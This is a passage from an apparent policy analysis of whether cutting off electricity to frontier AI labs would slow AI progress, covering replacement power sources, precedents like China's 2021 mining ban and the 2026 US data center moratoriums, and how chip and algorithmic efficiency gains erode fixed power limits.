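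Labs could quickly rent some of the capacity they lost, but building their own sites would take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data center takes one to three years to build and a large power plant takes two to three. A company new to a country also has to find land and partners. It could bring its existing chips, and a lab that lost power at home would have a strong reason to ship them rather than leave them idle, because the racks for a 10 GW cluster cost about $150 billion.

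Few countries could power several gigawatts of data centers at short notice. France could redirect some of its electricity exports, but Britain has little to spare. The most ambitious plan is the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, during the war in Iran, could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros said in Latitude Media's *Inside the AI power wars* that companies also differ in how willing they are to build outside the US. By 2030, moving abroad might replace 5 to 15 GW.

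The United States is unusually able to stop labs from moving their training abroad. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and most frontier labs are American companies that it could forbid to train elsewhere. Most other governments could do little to stop a lab from leaving. A US state acting alone would be in the weakest position, because a lab could build in a neighboring state.

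### Does power already limit AI?

How much power labs could replace depends on whether they are already getting all they can. If they are, they could not replace most of what they were denied. If chips or money hold them back instead, they could order more turbines and lease more sites than they do now.

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had similarly concluded in a study of scattered training sites that power is unlikely to slow AI much. That study relies on engineering and cost estimates rather than a record of completed projects.

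Events since then have mostly supported Epoch AI. Grid power for US data centers grew by 25% in 2025, or about 13 GW. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Latitude Media's *The great electron race* reports that OpenAI's partners have since planned one in Shackelford County, Texas, with up to 1.4 GW of gas generators. The New Mexico plant would be larger.

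The opposite view is common in Washington. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), takes as its premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing, then examines where demand is growing and what could meet it. Mark Zuckerberg has given more direct evidence, saying that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, though he benefits if governments make power easier to get.

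Works in Progress agrees that power is holding AI back but attributes this more to delivery than to generation. A typical power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024. In late 2025, data centers there were requesting connections for 143.5 GW, well above the state's record demand of 85.9 GW. Many of those requests are duplicates or speculative, so the total overstates real demand. But the delays are real. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a site 500 MW by 2027 and later postpone delivery to 2029 because they can't get transformers or circuit breakers.

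SemiAnalysis is more pessimistic than Works in Progress about the grid but more optimistic about AI data center construction. Its model of 40,000 power plants and other generating assets shows the US adding only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year. After accounting for peak demand and required reserves, SemiAnalysis projects that the US grid will have no room for new large customers by 2027. It still expects record data center construction, because developers will install their own generators.

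Horton's warning is about the 2030s. She starts with a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold increase would take them to 500 GW in 2035, more electricity than all US customers buy today. She argues that equipment makers won't expand fast enough to supply that because they remember the early 2000s. Utilities built more than 200 GW of plants then, but the demand didn't appear, and the transformer maker ABB had to close factories.

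Her evidence on factories and delivery times is stronger than her extrapolation. If the US already had 15 to 22 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, reaching 50 GW in 2030 would require it to grow two to three times, not ten. The same growth over the next five years would bring it to roughly 110 to 170 GW in 2035. To reach 500 GW by then, AI capacity would have to grow to around 100 GW by 2030, as Ostrovsky thinks it could, and then continue growing at the same rate.

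Until about 2030, difficulty getting power seems to delay developers and raise their costs, but not to cap the total they can obtain. Horton could still be right about the following decade. Labs are already buying much of the generating equipment that can be installed quickly, so if a government acted now, they couldn't replace a large loss all at once. They could get more equipment by outbidding other customers and paying factories to expand.

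### How much of a 10 GW denial would labs replace?

Suppose that at the start of 2027 the US government denies frontier labs 10 GW of grid power they would otherwise have had, but doesn't interfere with gas supplies, equipment sales or moves abroad.

Labs' own generation would probably replace the most power. US data centers together have about 4 GW of their own generation running now. In a middle scenario, that total reaches 9 GW at the end of 2027 (the midpoint of Thomas's range), 20 GW at the end of 2028 (half of what SemiAnalysis considers possible) and 35 GW at the end of 2029. In a slow scenario, it reaches 6, 11 and 18 GW on the same dates. In a fast scenario, it reaches 13 GW (Thomas's high case), 40 GW (all that SemiAnalysis considers possible) and 75 GW (all firm orders delivered).

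Labs would get some of this equipment without any denial. If they already buy about half of the new generators, roughly in line with their share of AI computing, and outbid other customers for half of the rest, they gain an extra quarter of the total. About a quarter of the machines would then stand by as spares. The power that labs gain is therefore:

additions since the end of 2026 × 0.25 × 0.75

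On the middle path, additions reach 31 GW after three years and replace 5.8 GW.

The estimates for smaller sites and moves abroad are rougher. In the low case, the government denies labs power at sites of every size. In the middle case, labs lease or connect an extra 0.5 GW a year at smaller sites. They also gain capacity abroad, with nothing in the first year but 1.5 GW by the end of the third. That is a small share of what foreign sites add, which is 3 to 7 GW each year.

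| Source of power | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own generation | 0.9 GW (0.4–1.7) | 3 GW (1.3–6.8) | 5.8 GW (2.6–13) |
| Smaller sites | 0.5 GW (0–1) | 1 GW (0–2) | 1.5 GW (0–3) |
| Sites abroad | 0 GW (0–0.5) | 0.5 GW (0–2) | 1.5 GW (0.5–4) |
| Total, up to 10 GW | 1.4 GW (0.4–3.2) | 4.5 GW (1.3–10) | 8.8 GW (3.1–10) |

Labs would replace about 15% of the lost power in the first year, nearly half by the end of the second and almost 90% by the end of the third. The range is wide because the pace depends mainly on how fast manufacturers can deliver engines and small turbines, and their output is changing quickly. The share of that output that labs could take from other buyers is a guess. If they could take only half as much, their own generation would replace 2.9 GW after three years, and the total replaced would fall to about 6 GW.

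Labs could also replace the power sooner if they had warning. If Congress debated the denial for a year before it took effect, labs could order equipment during the debate and might have a year's worth of replacement capacity ready on the first day. A sudden cut to running sites would give them no such head start.

If the government also cut off gas to new on-site plants, the middle estimate of how much power labs could replace in three years would drop from 8.8 GW to about 3 GW, plus whatever they could get from solar panels and batteries. It could also withhold more grid power from the start. Equipment deliveries limit how fast labs can replace power, however much they lose, so labs denied 30 GW would still be more than 20 GW short after three years.

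## What happened when states refused power to computing before?

Those replacement rates are forecasts, and no government has tested them by cutting off power to a frontier lab, but several have refused power to other kinds of computing. The largest case is China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, which is also the only case covered here in which a state shut down machines that were already running.

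### China's mining ban

Bitcoin miners compete to guess a number that the network's software will accept, and each winner receives new coins. The worldwide rate of guessing, called the hashrate, shows how much mining equipment is running. China had about half of the hashrate before it banned mining, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. In May and June 2021 the central government called for a crackdown, and provinces ordered mines to close.

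The amount of power the ban covered is uncertain. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that Bitcoin mining used about 89 billion kilowatt-hours worldwide in 2021, or 10 GW on average. It probably used nearer 12 GW at its peak in May, of which perhaps 6 GW was in China and covered by the ban.

The worldwide hashrate fell immediately. The centre recorded a 38% drop in June, and by early July the weekly average was about half its May peak. It passed that peak around December, about five months after the low point. Chinese machines restarting elsewhere account for only part of the recovery, because manufacturers also kept delivering new machines. These make more guesses per watt, so the hashrate probably recovered a little sooner than power use did.

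The United States gained the most. Its share of the hashrate rose from about 17% in April 2021 to 37.84% in January 2022, the latest month covered by Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Bitcoin Magazine reports that Kazakhstan had 13.22%, Canada 6.48% and Russia 4.66%. Kazakhstan's share had been about 18% in August 2021, but its grid ran short of power that winter and the operator cut off miners. Other small countries that take in displaced computing may soon have to refuse it as well.

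A lot of mining also stayed in China. The country's measured share dropped to zero in July 2021, but by January 2022 it was back at 21.11%, second only to the United States, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. The school locates miners by their internet addresses, and South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* explains that miners seem to have hidden behind overseas proxies until they felt safe, so the true share probably never reached zero. Because the worldwide total had returned to its old level, the fall in China's share from half to about a fifth means that the ban removed a little under 60% of the country's mining. Roughly 2.5 GW was still running, even though the government controls the grid and was well able to look for it.

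Miners had a good reason to restart quickly. Bitcoin's software releases about 900 coins a day however much power miners use, so when half of them stop, the rest soon earn about twice as much per machine. At a price of $40,000 a coin and 12 GW of mining, revenue comes to:

900 × $40,000 ÷ (12,000 MW × 24 hours) = $125 per MWh

At half the power, it would be $250. An AI data center earns about $1,630, so a lab could accept far worse sites and pay far more to move than a miner could.

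AI equipment is much harder to move than mining equipment, however. A mining machine draws about 3 kilowatts, runs independently, and needs little more than a power supply, a fan and an ordinary internet connection. An AI rack draws over 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling and very fast links to other racks. Few buildings can house thousands of these racks. Miners replaced the lost hashrate in five months, but the middle estimate is that US labs denied 10 GW would replace only about 15% of it in the first year.

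Frontier training would also be harder to hide than mining. At 3 kilowatts each, about 800,000 mining machines draw 2.5 GW, and their owners can scatter them among warehouses, farms and small hydroelectric stations. AI capacity is concentrated in a few enormous buildings. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 GW in advanced construction at 40 campuses, and its photographs show the cooling equipment outside. A lab might conceal its experiments, but it could hardly conceal a training run that draws 300 MW.

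The other difference is that advanced AI chips are scarcer than mining machines, and the United States already restricts where they can go. China made most of the world's mining machines and let their owners ship them abroad. Ontiveros and colleagues think the next shortage could be in chips rather than data centers. If so, a lab that lost power would find it easier to get data center space for the chips it owns than to buy more, and a government that tracked those chips would know where they went.

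### Singapore and Dublin

Singapore and Ireland refused new data centers and left existing ones alone. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), the government told the industry in 2019 that it was pausing growth because data centers use a lot of the city-state's land, water and energy. Singapore had more than 1 GW of data centers, and some projects already under way opened during the freeze, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres*.

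The pause lasted about three years. In 2022 the government began to ration new capacity through a competition, and in July 2023 awarded about 80 MW to four operators (EDB (2023)). A second round, open until March 2026, offered 200 MW, with more for projects that use green energy, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*. The two rounds total about 280 MW, less than a quarter of the IT power of Colossus 2.

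Much of the growth moved across the border to Johor, the nearest part of Malaysia. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* says global technology companies turned to Johor because Singapore has scarce land and strict rules. Johor had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021 and several hundred megawatts by 2025. Land and power are also much cheaper there, so Singapore's freeze was not the only cause.

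Ireland restricted grid connections for data centers without announcing a ban. In November 2021 its energy regulator told the grid companies to offer a data center a connection only if doing so suited the needs of the electricity system. The regulator said that a moratorium would be inappropriate, but *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, from the law firm William Fry, describes the direction as a moratorium in practice. The restriction fell mainly on the Dublin area, where data centers now use about half of all metered electricity. At the time of the direction, developers had contracts for about 1.8 GW and were seeking roughly 2 GW more.

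Four years later the regulator replaced the direction with a policy for all new applications, as Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) describes. A data center above about 10 MW must now provide its own dispatchable generation (plants that can run on demand), either on site or nearby. New renewable plants must supply at least 80% of its annual use, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026).

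Ireland's data centers kept growing during a freeze on new connections, because sites that already had contracts went on filling up. They used about 4 billion kilowatt-hours in 2021 (an average load of under 0.5 GW), or 14% of the country's electricity, and about 7 billion in 2024 (0.8 GW). Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain* puts their share at around 22%. Madrid, Milan and the Nordic countries also attracted many new data centers in those years, though it's hard to say how many would otherwise have gone to Dublin.

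A similar freeze would hold back frontier training even less at first, but perhaps more later. Many data centers in Singapore and Dublin serve customers who need quick responses or want their data kept nearby. A training run can be almost anywhere, so a lab has less reason to wait for a particular city to lift its freeze. But the largest runs outgrow their sites within a year or two. A bank's data center can fill up slowly under an old contract for 50 MW, while a lab whose power needs double every year would soon need more than its existing contracts allow.

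### The American bans of 2026

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first US state to impose a statewide moratorium on new data centers. According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul's order halts new data centers above 50 MW, and large projects of all kinds are seeking more than 12 GW of grid connections in the state. The order lasts up to a year, ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

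Texas matters far more to AI. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott stopped grid approvals for data centers until the state has audited every one that wants to connect (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) found that about 300 large projects could face delays but many others fall outside the order. In September, Abbott extended the pause to some state permits.

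Towns and counties moved faster than the states. They passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states on November 3, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters went against data centers in all but the one in Harwood, North Dakota.

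Most of these votes withhold very little power. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists only five full bans and twelve partial ones, along with three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Nine of the measures were not binding. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that several Ohio towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 MW. Those bans would keep out any frontier training site, but a developer can usually try another town.

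Estimates of what local opposition has stopped differ widely. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) found that developers had canceled at least $260 billion of projects in 2026 after sustained opposition, half of it between July and September. For the same three months, the climate company Relae counted 16 projects worth $64 billion, of which local governments stopped 11 and developers withdrew 5 (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost.

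Neither count is in gigawatts. At EPRI's construction costs, $260 billion would pay for about 7 GW of complete data centers, or 14 GW if the announced sums exclude the chips. But most of these projects were early proposals, and developers might have dropped many of them anyway.

The most direct estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which checked projects one by one and found that moratoriums will probably delay only three. Those three total about 2.3 GW, out of 21 GW planned in the areas the moratoriums cover. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares the 2.3 GW with the 38 GW SemiAnalysis expects to come online in the US in 2027, so the delayed capacity is about 6% of that year's growth. Most projects escape delay because they lie outside the banned area, already have the permit they need, or won't need one until the moratorium has expired.

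That figure leaves out the Texas permit freeze, which could be much bigger than all the local bans combined. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, call it the biggest single risk to the American buildout. They expect little effect in 2027, because builders have already started about three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the top 20 states. But construction has not started on most of the 62.2 GW of additions they forecast for 2028.

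The November elections made a long freeze more likely. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) lists nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or already imposed a pause. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, including 88.4 GW in Texas, where Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the state passes new laws. Most of the candidates promised similar pauses rather than permanent bans, and Thomas expects the 56.7 GW under construction nationwide to be less exposed to them.

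If Texas's share of the 2028 additions matches its share of the national pipeline, about 23%, a long enough freeze would delay roughly 14 GW. Perhaps half of that would have gone to frontier labs. This would be the first American restriction large enough that it could matter to them. State officials could also refuse air permits for the labs' own gas plants.

There is no public sign so far that a ban has delayed a frontier training run. The closest case is the blocked gas pipeline at OpenAI's site in New Mexico. Any effect would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary delays. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, expects 50–60% of data center projects to miss their developers' timelines.

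Frontier training is more exposed than the average American data center in that it depends on a handful of very large campuses. A state that had refused a site the size of Fairwater Wisconsin (2.7 GW) early enough would have withheld more power than 300 local moratoriums have.

### What none of these governments tried

In every case the activity could move elsewhere. Chinese miners could move to Texas, and a company that Singapore turned away could build an hour's drive away. Nobody knows how quickly mining would have recovered if the United States, Canada and Kazakhstan had banned it in the same month as China. The equivalent for AI would be withholding power in the US and the few other countries with several gigawatts to spare, and the mining ban is no evidence that this would fail.

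The cases are also weak evidence of how long a government can keep refusing power. Singapore, Ireland and the American states wanted to protect their grids, land or household bills, so they could relax their restrictions once they found terms that did so. A government that wanted to slow AI would have a reason to continue. China also had a reason to continue and has kept its ban, but a large part of the industry survived the first half-year.

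The mining ban is least useful as a guide to whether cutting power would slow AI progress. Within weeks of the ban, Bitcoin's software had made the guessing easier, and miners were soon producing the usual 900 coins a day with far less electricity. AI training has no such automatic adjustment, so a lab that lost half its power would need more efficient chips and methods to keep up its pace.

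## How fast do better chips and algorithms reduce the power a given model needs?

At the rates researchers have measured over the past decade, a lab that waits a year needs about a quarter as much power to train an equally capable model. Better algorithms account for more of this reduction than better chips do, but their contribution is much harder to measure.

### New chips

An H100 running at its rated power of 700 watts performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Nvidia's next chip, the B200, is 127% faster but draws 42% more power, so it performs only about 60% more operations per joule. The two chips came out two years apart, so EPRI puts the improvement at 27% a year. Google's TPU v6 is 67% more energy-efficient than its predecessor, which came out little more than a year earlier.

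Long-term trends are a more reliable guide than the gain from one chip generation to the next. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, though the confidence interval is wide (30–60%). The estimate for a broader set of chips is more precise, at 26% a year (23–29%). The 40% rate fits frontier labs better because it describes the chips they buy, and Epoch AI still uses roughly that figure.

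Chips won't reach the physical limits of energy efficiency soon. Computers of all kinds became about 55% more energy-efficient each year until 2000 and have gained about 30% a year since. EPRI cites an estimate that today's kind of processor could improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000. Even a 50-fold improvement would take about ten years at 50% a year.

### Less exact arithmetic

Chips can also save energy by using fewer bits for each number. In theory, halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per joule, because a chip can use smaller circuits and move half as much data.

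The newest chips rely heavily on this. Nvidia says a 100 MW data center can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which are used in the Vera Rubin system it began shipping in 2026. That is 2.5 kilowatts per chip including all overhead, compared with about 2.7 for the GB200 and 1.5 for the H100. Dividing each chip's peak speed by its share of the site's power gives the following figures.

| Chip | First shipped | Trillion operations per joule, 16-bit | Trillion operations per joule, 8-bit |
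| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1.6 | 7.0 |

Over four years, the number of operations chips perform per joule grew by about 24% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and about 51% a year in 8-bit arithmetic. Rubin chips can also train in 4-bit arithmetic, which doubles their 8-bit efficiency to 14 trillion operations per joule. A lab that moved from 16-bit training on H100s to 4-bit training on Rubins would get about 21 times as many operations per joule.

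That is the most a lab could gain, because coarser rounding can make training less accurate and faster chips spend more time waiting for data. Labs also can't repeat the gain many times, because a 4-bit number has few bits left to remove.

Actual training speeds have improved less than chip specifications have. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, times how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. In November 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported MLPerf results in which Vera Rubin trained up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the system it replaces. The gain per joule could be smaller, because the benchmark result compares speed rather than energy. Nvidia also projects a larger gain, with Vera Rubin training one type of very large model on a quarter as many chips as the GB200 would need.

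Efficiency gains may be larger for inference than for training. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than ten times as much work per watt as the previous generation when models run as agents. A lab that could serve its customers on a tenth of the power could use the rest for training. The figure comes from Nvidia, and few labs will gain that much across all their work.

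### Cooling and other overhead

AI chips use about 40% of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and losses in the electrical equipment.

Better cooling can reduce power use only a little further. Across the industry, the ratio of a data center's total energy use to that of its computing hardware fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022. Google reports an average of 1.1, and no site can go below 1. EPRI calculates that better cooling could cut energy use by at most about 9% at Google and about 20% at other large cloud companies. Vera Rubin achieves some of this saving by accepting cooling water at 45°C, which many sites can supply without refrigeration.

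Labs could gain more by keeping their chips busier. Utilization of 30–40% leaves room for at most a 2.5-fold improvement, but EPRI found no clear upward trend in utilization. Larger clusters make it harder to keep every chip supplied with data, which offsets some of the engineering progress.

### Labs have to replace their chips to benefit

A growing lab gets more efficient by adding new chips, but a lab with no spare power can add them only by removing old ones.

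One gigawatt can power about 400,000 Rubin chips. Park (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 chips. At that rate, replacing the hardware in a one-gigawatt data center would take all of Nvidia's Rubin shipments for more than five months, and every other large lab and cloud company wants the same racks.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Filling 1 GW takes about 5,600 racks, which would cost about $16 billion at the roughly $3 million per rack implied by Epoch AI's 10 GW example. Vera Rubin racks probably cost more, and Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing. But a gigawatt of AI capacity rents for about $11 billion a year. If new chips did twice the work on the same power, and rental prices for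 computing held steady, the extra computing would earn back $16 billion in about a year and a half.

A lab can keep its largest training run on the newest chips without replacing its whole fleet. If it has 5 GW in total and the run uses 1 GW, it needs new chips for only a fifth of its capacity, and customers can use the older ones. A government could prevent this by restricting chip sales as well as electricity, but it could not undo improvements in algorithms as easily.

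### How researchers measure better algorithms

A training method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match an older method's results. If a lab once needed 10^26 FLOP to train a model of a certain ability, and a new method needs only 2 × 10^25, the gain is five.

Researchers usually can't observe directly how fast better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs, because labs keep their methods and computing budgets private. Some researchers choose a level of ability and track the least compute that any model used to reach it each year. Others fit a statistical model to the scores, compute and release dates of many models. Both approaches depend on the few models whose compute is known. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models with and without a given method, but they then have to guess whether the result holds for models many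 thousands of times larger.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* analyzed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold improvement each year.

Other estimates from the same period are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another threefold estimate that researchers derived from the falling prices of open models.

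Newer estimates range much more widely. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to reconstruct past progress and could account for only about a 2.1-fold gain a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of ability, gives a main estimate of sixfold a year. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of tenfold a year.

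The highest estimates concern how fast other developers can catch up with a model that already exists. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, analyzes several levels of ability separately and estimates a median improvement of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold. Aaron Scher, who wrote the paper, expects about 20-fold over the following year.

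| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Range given | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | – | Known methods, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.8–5× | Early training, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× | Mostly early training |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | All training, including later stages |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | Catching up with existing models |

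### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, where labs have made some of their largest recent gains. Epoch AI estimates that teaching models to reason before answering improved results on some tests about as much as using ten times the training compute would have, although such models cost more to run. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 and left out most improvements in data.

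Matching a model's existing abilities is also easier than developing new ones. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an older, larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, similarly cautions that progress may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it produces new ones.

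The estimated rate also depends on which models it starts from. In a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader argues that the result depends heavily on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less. That seems a fair criticism of 60-fold as a general rate, but a state that wants to stop others from matching Grok 3 would still face the faster decline in required compute.

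Even the threefold figure is less certain than its interval suggests, because Ho's 2024 model assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now accepts that this is false and cites researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that true growth could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

Threefold remains a reasonable middle value for methods at the frontier, because several approaches yield it and it covers a long period. It may be too low for the past two years, when labs have spent billions of dollars on better data and post-training.

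### Chips and algorithms together

The two kinds of progress multiply. If a run's duration and utilization stay the same, the power needed to reach a fixed ability after t years is:

power today ÷ (hardware gain × algorithmic gain)^t

If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year and algorithms 3 times, the combined gain is 4.2-fold a year. A model that takes 1 GW to train today would need about 0.24 GW after one year and 0.06 GW after two. The slow case in the table uses the 26% hardware rate and the 2.1-fold algorithmic estimate from Gundlach and colleagues. The fast case uses EPRI's 52% hardware rate, which includes a move to lower precision, and Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold algorithmic gain.

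| Case | Combined yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 2.6× | 380 MW | 140 MW | 54 MW |
| Middle | 4.2× | 240 MW | 57 MW | 13 MW |
| Fast | 15× | 66 MW | 4 MW | 0.3 MW |

A lab that could get no new chips would still need less power to train a given model as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a training run that needs 1 GW today would need about 330 MW after one year and 110 MW after two.

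The fast case is more believable for one year than for three. By the end of the third year, a model that takes 1 GW to train today would need only two racks. Ho points out that tenfold yearly progress would mean a million-fold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, even though their designs are fairly similar. Better data might explain part of such a gain, but Ho is not sure it could explain enough.

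### What this does to a fixed limit

A limit on power that never changes becomes weaker every year. The time until a model that needs power P today can train within a limit L is:

ln(P/L) ÷ ln(combined yearly gain)

In the middle case, the power needed to train a 1 GW model falls to the 75 MW threshold in the Texas law in 1.8 years. This takes 2.7 years in the slow case and about one in the fast case. Falling to the 20 MW threshold in the Senate's moratorium bill takes 2.7 years, with a range of 1.4 to 4, though the bill also covers smaller sites that develop models at scale.

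To keep a model that takes 1 GW to train today out of reach, a state would have to lower its power limit by about three-quarters every year. A cap on training compute could fall somewhat more slowly, by two-thirds a year at the middle rates, because more efficient chips don't help a lab get around it.

If a state froze a lab at 1 GW, after two years the lab could train models that would need almost 18 GW with today's chips and methods. That is more power than the largest run in EPRI's forecast for 2030 would use. This estimate assumes that methods would improve as fast on a fixed power supply as they did while labs were expanding.

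### Would less power also slow the algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt that assumption. They trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed later improvements to see how much each contributed. Most gave less than a twofold gain. All the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, together gave a 7.9-fold gain at this size, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate results.

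They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute used for 2023 models gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

Dividing compute better between model size and data also saves more compute at larger scales. Labs followed a 2020 rule that favored larger models until researchers found in 2022 that data should grow as fast as model size. The correction makes almost no difference to small models but cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. Together with the move to transformers, it accounts for 88% of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

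Developers with more compute gain much more from algorithmic progress. The full set of methods improves efficiency 3,360-fold at the compute of 2023 models, but only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. Over 11 years, a 20-fold gain averages about 31% a year, which is slower than the progress in chips. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including a shortage of energy, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

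Other work also suggests that some algorithmic gains depend on large amounts of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted well-known methods by whether they have this dependence, then tried them on a small model. The compute-dependent methods, which tended to be the most important, did nothing or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which methods get so far ahead of the available compute that further improvements add nothing until compute catches up.

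*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates the evidence when it treats the bias toward large scale as conclusively shown. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the results for 2023 models extrapolate the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that their main conclusion holds when the difference between the two slopes changes by 25%, but they acknowledge that better settings might have made the LSTMs scale more like transformers.

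Scale-dependence would also hurt a lab with frozen power less than it first seems. A frontier lab limited to 1 GW would still train at an enormous scale, where a new design as good as the transformer would bring nearly its full benefit. The lab would lose only the further gains that its existing methods would have brought as compute grew, and it would keep some of those because better chips would keep raising its compute per gigawatt.

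Progress through better data may depend less on scale. Epoch AI thinks data quality could explain most of the recent gains, and notes that models improved a lot in a year when training compute grew little. But large models generate much of the better data, so this progress can depend on scale too.

A power shortage could delay the discovery of new methods as well as their benefits. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A method can also look bad at small scale but work at large scale, so a lab that can't run large tests might discard a useful one. For example, training GPT-2 to reason would probably have achieved nothing.

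Yet for many of the methods that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the first experiments were nearly as small as theirs. Limited power wouldn't prevent work of that size. A 10 MW site full of Rubin chips, running at 30% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, could perform about 1.8 × 10^24 operations a day, more than a million times the compute of the largest run in those experiments. Labs have also spent the past decade expanding, which gave them a strong reason to look for methods that work best at scale. If power stayed scarce for years, they would put more effort into methods that don't depend on scale.

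Nobody has directly tested how much having less compute slows a research team, so the size of the effect is a guess. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments to measure it in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

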